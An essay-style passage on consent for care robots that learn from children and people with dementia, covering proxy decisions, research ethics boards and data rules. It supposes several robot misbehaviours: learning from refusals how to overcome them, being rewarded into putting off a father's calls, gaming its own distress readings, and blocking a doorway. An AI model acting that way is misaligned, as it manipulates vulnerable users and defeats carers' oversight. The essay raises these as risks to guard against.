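A robot may treat a person's refusal as feedback. If it learns from faces, for example, it will try something else when the person grimaces. This is useful if they dislike a particular song, but if they want the robot to go away, it will use their refusals to learn how to get them to accept it. Staff therefore need to distinguish dislike of one action from refusal of the robot. When someone refuses the robot, staff should turn off the learning and take the robot away.

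### Should dissent always prevail?

The professionals in Paris did not treat a first refusal as final. One activity leader recalled that some people asked "do you take me for a fool?" and left the group, but that some of them later wanted to come back. A neuropsychologist would try several times but would not insist if the patient did not want to take part. Asking again can give people a chance to enjoy something they rejected on a bad day, but it can also wear them down.

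Suppose a woman does not want the robot and clearly objects to 80 per cent of offers. If staff offer it five times, there is a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) that at least one offer will get no clear objection. Staff who disregard her refusals as soon as she seems to accept would probably give her a robot she does not want.

Suppose that a woman who would enjoy the robot still refuses it on 30 per cent of occasions because she is tired or in pain. If staff initially think she is equally likely to want it or not, one refusal raises the probability that she does not want it to 73 per cent, a second on another day raises it to 88 per cent, and a third raises it to 95 per cent. These figures are invented and depend on each refusal being independent, but they support accepting every refusal for that day, offering the robot once or twice more on other days, and then stopping.

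The case for always honouring a person's dissent is stronger when she objects to the robot's learning than when she objects to its presence. A robot may bring someone her medicine or alert staff when she falls, so removing it as soon as she is annoyed could put her at risk. Turning off the learning leaves those functions in place.

A robot that doesn't learn may suit its user less well as her needs change, but a carer can still adjust its settings by hand. The same applies to a child whose therapy depends on a robot. Research rules sometimes allow adults to override a child's refusal of a treatment that could help her directly, but this exception would apply here only if the treatment depended on the robot's learning.

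### Asking more than once

Process consent, which the nursing researcher Jan Dewing developed for people with dementia, treats agreement as something to check throughout a study. Diaz and colleagues support this approach because capacity can fluctuate and dementia progresses. In the observational study in the dementia care unit, for example, researchers obtained consent or assent at enrolment and revisited it at every session. They also kept no record of interactions with people who had not agreed to take part. A learning robot would need a similar way to exclude data from a visitor who walks into the room.

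When a learning robot's behaviour changes, that is also a reason to ask for consent again, even from an adult whose capacity has stayed the same. A useful conversation would begin by describing the change: "In the spring it waited for you to call. Now it comes when you look sad. Do you want it to keep doing that?" This gives the person information that nobody had when they first agreed.

Repeated requests can tire or upset people, and if the robot has learned to please its user, she may find it harder to refuse each time. Keeping a copy of the starting policy and letting her spend a session with it before she decides could reduce the robot's influence. She could then compare the two versions, and during that session the robot would not use what it had learned about winning her approval. However, a sudden change in a familiar robot's behaviour could distress someone with advanced dementia,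 so staff may do better to take the robot away for a while and watch whether she looks for it.

Staff can look for signs of assent or dissent at every session without asking questions, and save full explanations for important changes in what the robot does or who uses its data. If the person could consent at first but no longer can, her earlier agreement is good evidence of her wishes about the robot as it was then, but weaker evidence of what she would want now that it has changed. Somebody else then has to judge what she would have said about the changes.

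## When someone else decides: parents, relatives and legal representatives

If a person cannot consent to training a robot, a parent, relative or legal representative may be able to give permission instead. This proxy needs the authority to decide and a standard to decide by. The most developed standards come from medicine. Scholten and Gather (2017), in *Adverse consequences of article 12 of the UN Convention*, set out the order in which they usually apply to adults:

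1. If the person wrote an advance directive, a document that records what they would want if they lost capacity, others should follow it unless they have strong reasons not to.
2. Without a directive, the proxy should follow any preference the person expressed while they had capacity.
3. If the person expressed none, the proxy should use substituted judgement and choose what the person would have chosen.
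4. If nobody can work that out, the proxy should act in the person's best interests. In medicine this once meant the treatment with the best prognosis, but it now includes the person's values and their well-being beyond health.

Countries differ in the details. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act requires anyone deciding for a person who lacks capacity to act in that person's best interests, taking into account their past and present wishes. An advance decision is binding under the Act only if it refuses medical treatment, so a signed note refusing robots would be strong evidence of the person's wishes but would not be binding.

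Scholten and Gather discuss treatment decisions that are urgent and unavoidable. Doctors have to decide what to do about a broken hip, even if they decide not to treat it. Training a robot is optional, so a proxy who is unsure can keep its learning turned off. She therefore needs a better reason to agree to the learning than she would need to agree to treatment in a hospital.

### Where a proxy's authority comes from

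*Surrogate Decision Making*, a review for healthcare providers, traces the idea of deciding for someone else to the English common law of agency, under which one person authorises another to act for them. This model fits a father who appoints his daughter while he has capacity, because her authority comes from him and he can limit it. It fits less well when a court appoints a guardian or the law names the next of kin as decision-maker.

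Even people who plan ahead are unlikely to have mentioned robots. In the United States, advance directives grew out of disputes about life support. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes how the *Quinlan* and *Cruzan* court cases helped to secure the right to refuse life support in advance. It adds that many people still never complete a directive.

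Parents get their authority from the law rather than from the child, because a young child cannot decide and someone has to. They can make little use of substituted judgement, because a four-year-old has never had capacity and so has no earlier, considered view to reconstruct. They have to rely on her best interests and what she seems to like.

Parental authority also shrinks as the child grows up. In the *Gillick* case of 1985, the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, held that parents' authority yields to the child's once she understands enough to decide for herself. Parents who let a robot learn from their daughter when she was four would therefore have less authority to renew that permission when she is 14. If they also agreed to pooled training, her reactions at four may still affect how other people's robots behave when she is an adult, and she may have no practical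 way to withdraw them.

### Care, research and personal data

A daughter who can make decisions about her father's care does not automatically have authority over his participation in research or his personal data. In England and Wales, he can give her a lasting power of attorney for health and welfare, which covers care. If researchers want to include him in a study after he has lost capacity, they must ask someone close to him what he would have wanted, but that person advises the researchers and does not consent for him. Under European data protection law, consent to the use of personal data normally has to come from the person the data describes, and being his daughter does not in itself entitle her to give it. A company may also claim a legal ground other than consent and use the data without asking anyone.

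One robot can involve all three kinds of authority. It might remind the father to drink, be used in a university trial and send his reactions to its manufacturer. If his daughter signs a single form for all three uses, her signature could be valid for the reminders, count only as advice for the trial and have no legal force for the data.

In *Ethical Robot Design Considerations for Individuals Suffering from a Neurodegenerative Disease*, Sylvester, Temesgen and colleagues note that people with reduced cognitive abilities may be unable to consent to the collection of personal data for training assistive robots. They call for proxy consent or advance directives in such cases, but do not discuss whether a proxy for care also has authority over data.

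They also recommend federated learning, in which the data stays on the user's device. This makes leaks less likely, but each device still sends what it has learned to a shared model. Although the father's recordings would never leave his home, they would still help train robots for strangers. Federated learning therefore eases the worry about recording, but pooling what the devices learn would still require permission.

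### How well proxies predict

Substituted judgement assumes that proxies can tell what the person would have chosen. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, reviewed 16 studies that tested this. In each study, patients said which treatments they would want in imagined situations, and their proxies separately predicted the answers. Across 2,595 patient–proxy pairs and 151 situations, the proxies were right 68 per cent of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them.

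The same researchers explain in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* that more than 90 per cent of these situations involved treatment needed to save or prolong life. A daughter may know her father's taste in music better than his views on ventilators, but she may never have heard him talk about data. The patients also had to imagine what they would want after losing capacity, and nobody can check whether they were right. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports that proxies in the review were right 79 per cent of the time when the question concerned the patient's current state of health, but only 58 per cent when it involved dementia.

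Even these percentages can overstate how well proxies know a patient's wishes, because a choice that nearly everyone makes is easy to predict. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* asked 200 pairs about four decisions after an imagined stroke. One was whether to join a randomised trial, and proxies predicted the patient's answer correctly 74 per cent of the time. But 78.5 per cent of the patients had said no, so a proxy who always guessed "no" would have been right more often. Of the 27 proxies who thought the patient would join, 18 were wrong. Joining a trial is closer to training a robot for others than most treatment decisions are, because a trial is partly meant to benefit future patients.

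Later studies show little improvement. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reviewed research on end-of-life decisions and found a median accuracy of 71 per cent, with a range of 33 to 100 per cent. Earlier conversations helped in some of the studies but not in others. In one study of 267 pairs, carers generally knew which values mattered to the person but underestimated the importance of 16 of the 24 values.

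In a very small study from the same review, with just 14 patient-proxy pairs, all the proxies who watched a video of someone with advanced dementia correctly predicted the patient's preference, compared with a third of those who heard only a description. This suggests that proxies judge better when they can see what they are deciding about. Showing a proxy what a robot has learned before asking her to approve it would take little effort.

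Some proxies do not try to predict what the patient would want. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers asked 26 experienced proxies about software that would estimate a patient's wishes. Five said they would not use it because they decided according to the patient's best interests. A common view was that the proxy, not the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78 per cent of proxies gave more attention to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences.

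Scholten and Gather do not think inaccuracy discredits proxies, because the alternatives may be no better. They cite a study in which 83 per cent of patients whose preferences had been overridden while they lacked capacity later approved of the treatment. Unlike those patients, a person with advancing dementia usually cannot look back and judge the decision.

### When the choice is about technology

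Relatives may be particularly poor judges of technology that also reassures them. *Why older adults and their children disagree about in-home surveillance technology* (Berridge and Wetle, 2019) is based on separate interviews with ten mothers and their adult children about three ways for families to monitor someone remotely. The mothers lived alone, received meals at home and had several chronic conditions, but showed no signs of dementia.

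| Technology | Mothers open to using it | Children open to their mother using it |
|---|---|---|
| Location tracking | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Activity sensors in the home | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Cameras | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Whenever a mother and child disagreed, the child was in favour and the mother against. One daughter said her mother "wouldn't mind any of it", but the mother had compared home sensors to the Gestapo. Three children who were already considering a camera said it would not affect their mother's privacy at all, but all three mothers strongly objected to cameras because of privacy.

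All ten children thought their mother would not understand how the devices worked, but every mother could explain them after hearing a short description. Seven children thought it was not important for her to understand fully. Nine were confident they could talk her into it, and one said, "I could get her to do anything I wanted."

The mothers had reasons that their children might not have guessed. One worried that a camera would catch her taking forbidden food from the fridge. Another did not want sensors to reveal a romantic relationship that her family might disapprove of. A robot that learns from a person's reactions could reveal similar things.

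Ten pairs are too few to show how common such disagreements are, and relatives are not always the ones keener on the robot. In *Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care*, 18 of 20 family carers strongly opposed using a robot to care for older people, even for a few hours. *The Effects of Stakeholder Perceptions on the Use of Humanoid Robots* reports that older people rated a robot more highly as a companion and assistant than professional carers did. A proxy can therefore refuse a robot the person would have liked or accept one they would not, perhaps because the proxy has mistaken their own view for that person's.

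### Planning while the person can still decide

One remedy is to ask people before they lose capacity. Berridge, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Advance Planning for Technology Use in Dementia Care*, tested Let's Talk Tech, a web program that a person with mild Alzheimer's disease and a care partner work through together at home. It covers location tracking, home sensors, cameras and companion robots that use AI to help them talk. It explains what each technology does, its main risks and benefits, and the alternatives. The person with dementia then records whether they would want the technology, refuse it or accept it on certain conditions. The two of them can change the record later.

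*Let's Talk Tech* (Berridge, 2024) reports on a pilot in which 33 pairs, each made up of a person and their care partner, enrolled and 29 finished. Afterwards, care partners reportedly knew the person's preferences significantly better and felt better prepared to decide. The pilot had no comparison group. All but one of the pairs were spouses, so it provides little evidence about adult children. It also can't show whether care partners who know the person's wishes now will follow them years later.

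A written record helps with that problem because other people can hold the proxy to it. Berridge, Turner and colleagues (2025) tried the program with 15 more pairs in *Sharing Patient Technology Preferences With Dementia Care Networks*, and ten care partners wanted to share the record with relatives. Thirty of the 32 clinicians they surveyed wanted to see their patients' records.

For a learning robot, the record would need to cover more than whether the person accepts a companion robot. A useful entry might read: "It may learn my songs and my routine. It may not learn how to stop me going out. Ask my sister before sending anything to the company." The writer only has to state which aims she accepts and whom she trusts to judge the rest, without foreseeing what the robot will become.

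### Support instead of a substitute

Some disability advocates reject proxy decisions for adults altogether. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, which means the power to hold rights and make legally effective decisions. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2014), which monitors the treaty, concluded in its *General comment No. 1* that countries must therefore abolish substitute decision-making and instead support disabled people in making their own decisions.

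The Committee argues that everyone has legal capacity because they are human. It objects to tests of mental capacity because they take legal capacity away from disabled people based on a guess about how their minds work, while other adults may make foolish decisions without being tested. It says the state should instead provide whatever helps a person decide, such as a trusted supporter, simpler information or ways to communicate without speech. If significant efforts fail to establish what someone wants, supporters should act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences". The Committee rejects the best-interests standard for adults, but not for parents deciding for young children.

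*General comment No. 1 (2014) Corrigendum* (2018) later made this position stricter by changing an "and" to an "or" in the definition of substitute decision-making. The original definition required three features: a person loses legal capacity, someone else can appoint a proxy against that person's will, and the proxy decides according to the person's objective best interests. A proxy who used substituted judgement arguably fell outside it. Under the corrected wording, any one of the features is enough.

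Some of the Committee's best arguments come from cases of dementia. In *Dementia, Treatment Decisions, and the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons*, De Sabbata (2020) points out that capacity fades gradually, so there may be no clear moment when someone loses it. An assessment can be out of date within a day. Some people who seemed to have no view express one clearly in a quieter room or after a simpler explanation.

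The argument is even stronger for robots than for medicine. Critics of the Committee usually point to emergencies, such as a patient in a coma or a man with psychosis who refuses food because he believes it is poisoned. Stopping a robot from learning does not put anyone in comparable danger, so the need to protect a person is a poor reason to override their wishes about whether it learns from them.

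Scholten and Gather's main reply is that proxies would still make decisions under the Committee's approach, but less visibly. If a man cannot understand a decision even with help, whoever interprets his wishes is in effect deciding for him. The law would still treat the decision as his own, so he would be responsible for it and the interpreter would be hard to challenge. Scholten and Gather propose giving people all available support first, and appointing a proxy only for decisions they still cannot make.

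This reply is especially strong for a learning robot, because a supporter would interpret a man's wishes from his smiles, and the robot may have learned to make him smile. An openly named proxy at least has to explain why she took the smiles as a sign of what he wanted. But the Committee is right that support should come first. Berridge and Wetle found that all ten mothers understood what their children thought they could not, which shows how easily families skip that support.

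A compilation by the International Disability Alliance (2025) shows that the Committee still tells governments to abolish guardianship, but *Psychiatric Advance Directives Under the Convention on the Rights of Persons* notes that other UN human rights bodies disagree.

### Consent that falls short of the full standard

In *Consent to the Use of Companionship Robots by Mentally Disordered Persons*, the philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio argues that people with dementia may be able to consent to companion robots even if they do not meet the usual test of capacity. He suggests that writers on robots such as the seal Paro have neglected consent because they assume that these patients cannot give it. He draws on John Stanton-Ife's claim, made in a legal debate about sex, that people who are not fully rational or autonomous can still, under certain conditions, validly consent to activities they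 find desirable.

The comparison works well for holding a robot seal, because a woman can tell directly whether she wants to hold it. It works less well for training, which she may not notice, and hardly at all for pooled training, which gives her no experience she could find desirable.

In *Social and Assistive Robotics in Dementia Care*, Ienca, Jotterand and colleagues (2016) make recommendations for research and everyday use that aim to protect users while preserving the benefits. Their advice on consent draws largely on an Alzheimer Europe report on the ethics of dementia research. Research standards are a demanding starting point for a product, but a family that buys a robot has no research team to explain it, check for assent or take responsibility for what happens.

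A drawing course in Amsterdam shows how a carer can be involved in consent without taking over the decision. *LLM-enhanced Interactions in Human-Robot Collaborative Drawing with Older Adults* (Bossema, Ben Allouch and colleagues, 2025) describes the course, which ran for eight sessions in 2024 and had 18 participants aged 65 and over who lived independently. All 18 gave informed consent, and the four who had mild cognitive impairment completed their forms together with their informal carers.

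The researchers had a lot to explain. Participants drew with small vibrating robots, wheeled robots and a robot arm. In the last three sessions, the arm photographed their work and sent the photos to GPT-4o, a commercial AI model, which helped choose what to draw or commented on the picture. The researchers also filmed the sessions and recorded discussions. They changed the activities from week to week based on what they saw, but the robots did not train themselves on the participants' reactions.

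"Jointly" can mean that a carer reads the form aloud while the participant decides, that both have to agree, or that the carer decides while the participant signs. Mild cognitive impairment does not imply a lack of capacity, so the carer should normally only help. A form could have separate lines for the participant's decision and the carer's account of the help they gave, to make clear whose decision counts if the two disagree.

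### A daughter decides for her father

A man with moderate dementia might live at home with a talking robot that plays music, chats and reminds him to drink. His daughter, who has power of attorney for his care, might receive a form from the manufacturer with a single box to tick. She would do better to treat the form as four decisions.

He may well be able to decide for himself whether to be with the robot, and if so she has no decision to make. If he cannot, his behaviour around the robot is better evidence than her prediction. She can add what strangers do not know, for instance that he always talks back to the radio and is not distressed when he does.

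When deciding whether to allow recording, she should consider what he was like before his illness. A man who drew the curtains at dusk and never discussed his health would probably object to a camera, even if he no longer notices it. If she wants the recordings to check that he is safe, she should ask whether he would have let her watch. She cannot consent for the nurse or the neighbour who drops in.

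Someone who decides for another person has the strongest authority to permit learning when the robot being trained is that person's own. The person gets the benefit, and the decision-maker can see how the robot changes and turn the learning off. But the decision-maker also has an interest in what the robot learns.

Suppose he phones her six times a night. If the robot talks to him, he enjoys it and calls her only three times. If it tells him firmly that she will not answer, he is upset but doesn't call. A robot that earns one point for each call it prevents will score three for talking and six for putting him off, so it will learn to put him off. If his enjoyment adds two points and his distress subtracts two, talking scores five and putting him off scores four, so the robot will learn to talk to him. Whoever sets those weights is therefore choosing how the robot treats him.

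Her wish for sleep is not simply selfish, because if she collapses from exhaustion, he may have to move into a care home, which he might dread more than an unanswered phone. Under substituted judgement, she can give her own rest as much weight as he would have given it. But she is a poor judge of that at four in the morning. Any goal that makes him easier to look after should therefore require the agreement of someone who does not benefit from his being quieter, such as another relative or an independent advocate.

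When a representative decides whether a man with dementia should help train robots for other people, the usual standards give her little support. He probably left no directive about it. His best interests rarely favour it, because the benefit goes mainly to the company and its other customers. She could use substituted judgement, which means choosing as he would have chosen, but she would need evidence about this particular choice. A man who volunteered for medical research might gladly help other people with dementia but refuse to help a company sell robots.

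Suppose that 30 per cent of people in his position would have agreed, and that proxies predict correctly 68 per cent of the time whichever answer is right. A proxy's yes will then be right only 48 per cent of the time, and a proxy's no 83 per cent. The 30 per cent is invented, but a proxy's yes is weak evidence whenever most people would refuse. A wrong yes is also harder to reverse, because his reactions may already be part of a model that nobody can easily untrain. After a wrong refusal, the company can ask again if she finds, for example, an old letter that changes her mind. A discount for sharing his data would give her another reason to agree, even if he would have refused.

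Parents are in an even weaker position. A small child has no history of volunteering or guarding her privacy, so her parents cannot claim to know that she would have wanted to help.

If proxies always refuse, developers will train robots mostly on people without dementia. Facial analysis software is already less accurate for people with dementia, and the robots would work worst for those who most need to be understood. Developers can reduce this problem by asking people in the early stages, who can often decide for themselves and can say whether their permission should continue after they lose capacity. For people who never had that chance, a relative's signature on a company's form is not enough. Research that includes them at least requires prior review by a committee that has no caregiving responsibilities for them and no commercial interest in the product.

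## What research ethics boards require, and where their authority ends

Before a university tests a learning robot on children or people with dementia, an independent committee normally has to approve the study. This committee is called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States and a research ethics committee in most other countries. It can approve the study, require changes or reject it. American boards mainly apply the Common Rule, a policy that federal agencies have shared since 1991. According to the US Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), each board needs at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other tie to the institution.

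### The cases behind the rules

Willowbrook State School in New York was an institution for children with intellectual disabilities. The state planned it for 3,000 residents, but it eventually held about 6,000, and nearly all of them caught hepatitis. From 1956, researchers deliberately infected some newly admitted children with the virus to learn how to control the disease.

Krugman (1986), in *The Willowbrook Hepatitis Studies Revisited*, defended the experiments he had helped to run. He argued that most newly admitted children would have caught hepatitis anyway, that it was mild at their age, and that a special unit protected them from other infections. All the parents had given permission. Later parents toured the unit in small groups, could talk to their own doctors, and had about two weeks to decide.

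However, the school was so crowded that many families could get a place only by enrolling their child in the hepatitis programme. According to The New York Review of Books, critics therefore said the parents had consented under duress. A thorough explanation does not make a choice free if refusing means losing care the family needs. Official approval did not protect the children either. The university's medical faculty, two state departments and a military research board had all approved the first proposal.

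In 1963, doctors at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients. *Back to WHAT?* describes how the lead researcher, Chester Southam, had already found that people with cancer rejected such cells more slowly than healthy prisoners did. He wanted to know whether the cancer or general frailty caused the delay. The doctors told the patients they were having a skin test, according to Missouri Western State University, and the authorities later found the researchers guilty of fraud, deceit and unprofessional conduct. The patients' frailty made them both useful to the study and easier to mislead. Telling a nursing home resident about a friendly robot seal without mentioning that it learns from her would be far less dangerous, but it would also omit the fact she most needs to know.

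In *Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute* (2001), Maryland's highest court ruled that parents cannot consent to research that offers a child no treatment and poses any risk to her health. It later explained that "any risk" meant more than the minimal risk found in any activity. In the 1990s the institute, a Baltimore research centre linked to Johns Hopkins University, had studied whether cheaper repairs to homes with lead paint would protect children. Families with young children lived in the homes while researchers measured the lead in the children's blood. The court also criticised the IRB for suggesting how the researchers could present the study as beneficial to children in the comparison group.

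### Four categories of research with children

The extra US rules for children, known as Subpart D, apply to research that HHS conducts or supports. They divide studies by risk and by whether the child herself might benefit. Minimal risk means the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than in daily life or routine examinations.

| Risk and benefit to the child | What the board must find | Permission |
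|---|---|---|
| No more than minimal risk | The researchers have adequate plans for seeking assent and permission | One parent may be enough |
| More than minimal risk, with a prospect of direct benefit | The benefit justifies the risk, and the balance is at least as good as with the alternatives | One parent may be enough |
| Slightly more than minimal risk, with no direct benefit | The study resembles experiences the child would have anyway and is likely to yield vital knowledge about her disorder or condition | Normally both parents |
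| Any other study | The study could help with a serious problem affecting children, and HHS approves it after consulting experts and the public | Normally both parents |

Every category also requires plans for seeking assent from children who are able to give it. The board judges that ability by their age, maturity and psychological state. It can allow a study to proceed without assent if the children are too young to consult, or if the study offers an important benefit that they could not get elsewhere.

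The lessons in which pupils taught French to a robot would almost certainly count as minimal risk. A therapy robot for autistic children might pose more risk but also benefit them directly. The board should then separately assess the pooling of children's reactions to train robots for other people. The rules require the benefit to come from the procedure that creates the risk, so a child's progress in therapy cannot justify using her reactions in this way.

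Healthy preschoolers have no disorder or condition for researchers to study. The local board therefore could not approve a study by itself if the robot exposed them to even slightly more than minimal risk without benefiting them, whether or not their parents agreed.

Some classroom studies need no full review. The Common Rule exempts research on normal educational practices in ordinary educational settings, including research with children, if it is unlikely to harm pupils' learning. Using a robot that tests different responses and reads faces is hardly a normal practice yet, but researchers will find it easier to claim the exemption as such robots become more common in schools.

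### Adults who cannot consent

The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) lists special HHS rules for pregnant women, fetuses and newborns, for prisoners, and for children. There are no such rules for adults with cognitive impairment. Boards must take particular care with people whose decision-making is impaired, and a legally authorised representative can consent for them. But the Common Rule sets no special limit on the risk to these adults and does not require their assent, whereas the HHS rules for children generally require the child's assent.

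The United States has twice considered closing this gap. In 1978 a national commission proposed rules for research on people living in psychiatric and similar institutions. As in the rules for children, riskier studies would have had to meet stricter conditions. Boards could also have appointed a "consent auditor" to watch how researchers obtained consent. The government drafted regulations but never adopted them.

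In 1998 the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, which advised the president, proposed protections for research participants whose mental disorders might affect their capacity to make decisions. An independent professional would normally have assessed that capacity in studies with more than minimal risk. Boards that regularly reviewed research on people with these disorders would have needed at least two members familiar with the disorders. This proposal also never became a regulation.

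In England and Wales, sections 30 to 34 of the Mental Capacity Act set rules for research involving people who cannot consent. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's guidance on medical research, also covers such people, and its 2024 version warns that leaving vulnerable groups out of research can harm them.

| Rules | Who is asked | Limit on research with no benefit to the person | If the person objects |
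|---|---|---|---|
| US Common Rule | A legally authorised representative | No special limit | No special rule |
| 1998 US proposal | A representative | Above minimal risk, the person's own earlier authorisation or approval involving a national panel | Researchers must stop |
| Mental Capacity Act | Someone who knows the person, or an independent nominee, who gives advice | Negligible risk and no significant interference with freedom or privacy | Researchers must stop, with narrow exceptions for the person's protection or comfort |
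| Declaration of Helsinki, 2024 | A legally authorised representative | Minimal risk and burden | Researchers should respect the refusal |

The Act also requires the research to concern the person's condition or its treatment, and researchers must show that they could not do it as effectively with people who have capacity. A study to make facial analysis software work for people with dementia could meet both conditions. Testing a general household robot in a dementia unit because residents had plenty of time would meet neither. A robot with a camera in someone's bedroom might fail the privacy condition, even if it posed no physical danger.

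Some participants will lose capacity during a long study. Section 34 deals only with projects that began before these rules took effect. Researchers starting a new study should therefore seek approval at the start that covers participants who may later become unable to consent, even if those participants signed a consent form earlier.

### Is the robot's experimenting a minimal risk?

The Common Rule measures a study's risk against the risks of daily life but does not specify whose. If the comparison were with participants' own lives, the risk would look small wherever conditions were already bad. Krugman relied on a similar comparison to defend Willowbrook, stressing that children elsewhere in the school faced even more infections. A robot would pass such a test if it distressed a neglected resident no more than her usual day does. It is safer to compare the risk with the daily life of someone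 who is well cared for, while still allowing for the resident's own sensitivity to noise or sudden movement.

The board then has to consider which actions the robot may try and how often. The preschool robot Tega at first chose at random among its seven responses three-quarters of the time, so each response would come up this way in about 11 per cent of turns if the random choices were spread evenly. Suppose a care robot works similarly, and one of its responses distresses a resident 5 per cent of the time. Over 100 turns, random choices of that response alone would have a 42 per cent chance of distressing her at least once. If the robot chose at random only a quarter of the time, the chance would be 16 per cent.

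Whether a study that may distress participants is minimal risk depends on how severe the distress is. A child who sees a robot yawn has had more upsetting experiences in the playground, but a person with dementia may take hours to recover from a fright. Researchers can reduce the risk by removing the robot's frightening response.

A robot that can invent new actions is much harder to assess, because nobody can list what it might try. A judgement of minimal risk depends on anticipating harm, so a board has no good basis for making one unless the researchers limit the robot's actions.

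### When learning changes what the board approved

Researchers must not change an approved study until the board has reviewed the change, unless they need to remove an immediate hazard. A learning robot may change its policy after every response. The robot Tega told 22 children roughly 423 story sentences each. If it had changed its policy after every sentence, and each change had needed approval, the board would have had to review about 9,300 changes.

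A more workable approach is to include the method of learning in the protocol that the board approves. The protocol would set out the signals the robot learns from, the reward, the possible actions, the learning rate and how often the robot experiments. Updates within those limits would follow the approved protocol, much as researchers in a drug trial can raise or lower doses according to a rule in theirs. Adding a microphone or a new action would change the protocol and need fresh approval.

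Under this approach, a robot can still pick up a harmful habit, such as lying still until someone strokes it, without leaving its approved limits. Researchers must promptly report unexpected problems that put people at risk, but someone has to notice them first. The protocol could also require a new review when the robot's behaviour changes by more than an agreed amount, for example if it ignores a resident twice as often as it did at the start.

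Without such a condition, the board might not look at the study again. For listed kinds of minimal-risk research, it can use a faster procedure in which one experienced reviewer replaces the full meeting. Since the 2018 revision, studies reviewed this way no longer need a yearly review unless the board asks for one. Skipping the yearly review makes sense for a questionnaire, but not for a robot that keeps changing.

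The rules may become looser still. HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* says the department is considering more exemptions for low-risk research and more flexible review of "de minimis" (trivial) protocol changes, to reduce the burden on researchers and boards. *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026) reported that HHS had not yet published its proposal by September 2026. For a learning robot, a change that looks trivial on paper may matter a great deal, because adjusting the learning rate alone can change how quickly the robot drops a woman's favourite song.

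### A rule for stopping

Where appropriate, the Common Rule requires a plan for monitoring data to keep participants safe. Large drug trials often have an independent data monitoring board, which reviews results as they come in and can recommend stopping the trial early. A similar board for a robot study could stop the robot from learning without ending the study.

Suppose residents show clear distress in 10 per cent of sessions before the robot starts to learn. The monitoring board could pause the learning for any resident who is distressed in three of her next ten sessions, or it could wait for four. The table shows how often each rule would work if the sessions were independent.

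| Pause after distress in at least | Chance of pausing if distress is still at 10 per cent | Chance of pausing if distress has risen to 40 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 sessions | 7% | 83% |
| 4 of 10 sessions | 1% | 62% |

With 20 residents, the stricter rule would cause at least one needless pause 77 per cent of the time. Needlessly stopping a drug trial could deny patients a useful treatment, but a resident whose robot stops learning still has the robot and everything it has learned about her. The monitoring board can therefore reasonably act on weak evidence.

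A person should judge the distress, because a robot that learns from faces may have learned to improve its own readings. Distress may also rise because someone's dementia has progressed, so a comparison group whose robot does not learn, like the one in the first Tega study, would help show whether the learning caused the increase. A few events, such as a robot blocking a doorway to keep someone in the room, should stop the learning for everyone at once.

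### What boards now ask about AI

Universities have started to give their boards and researchers guidance on AI. NC State University's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Generative AI (GAI)* covers AI that interacts with participants, serves as an intervention or manipulates their surroundings, so it would apply to a learning robot. Rutgers' *AI in Human Subjects Research* (2026) introduces a guide to help researchers explain AI in their studies and obtain consent. Northeastern University's *New Form* (2025) includes questions for researchers about problems such as bias and hallucinations (false statements an AI system presents as fact).

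A board reviewing a talking robot also needs to know how the robot could change after approval. Eto, Miller and Lifson (2026) warn that traditional boards struggle to keep pace with AI in healthcare, which can leave gaps in risk assessment and delay reviews. They propose matching the review to a project's stage of development and its possible effect on people. Under such a scheme, a robot that learns from simulated patients would need little scrutiny until it began working with real patients.

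Under the Common Rule, boards weighing a study's risks should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying its findings. In 2022 an advisory committee to HHS noted that most boards would read this as barring them from considering harm to groups. Yet boards may count the benefits of new knowledge to society. If researchers use children's reactions to train a shared model, a board can count better robots for future children as a benefit, but it may feel unable to consider that those robots could also learn to manipulate children.

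Researchers who reuse existing data can avoid full review. They usually qualify for an exemption if they record the data so that nobody can readily identify the people in it, and do not contact or re-identify them. The committee concluded that much AI research complies with the rules but may not protect people well enough. The Congressional Research Service still listed this as an open question for policymakers in April 2026.

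### When a company is only improving its product

The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". When a robot learns that one woman likes jazz, nobody is trying to add to general knowledge. Training on data pooled from many users is closer to research, because the company wants to know what works for people in general. But if the company uses the findings only to improve its robots and doesn't intend to publish them, it can say that it is developing a product.

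The Common Rule usually does not cover a company that receives no federal money, even if the company clearly does research. Sedenberg, Chuang and Mulligan (2016), in *Designing Commercial Therapeutic Robots for Privacy Preserving Systems*, note that therapeutic robots therefore lose ethical oversight when they leave the laboratory. Medical products are a partial exception, because the US Food and Drug Administration has its own rules for clinical studies. The robot seal Paro is a medical device in the United States, but Sedenberg and colleagues note that this status does not control how anyone uses the data the robot collects.

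In one hypothetical case, a 60-year-old woman with early Alzheimer's disease joins a supervised study of a robot that helps with memory. When the study ends, the ethics board is no longer responsible for her. She buys the same robot, but her health data now lacks the federal privacy protection it had under her doctor's care. The robot company sells the data, and an insurer uses it to refuse her a new life insurance policy.

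The Mental Capacity Act's research rules apply whether or not the research is publicly funded, and a 2002 Maryland law extended the Common Rule to all research on people in the state. But under both laws, someone still has to decide whether a company's work counts as research.

### The Facebook experiment

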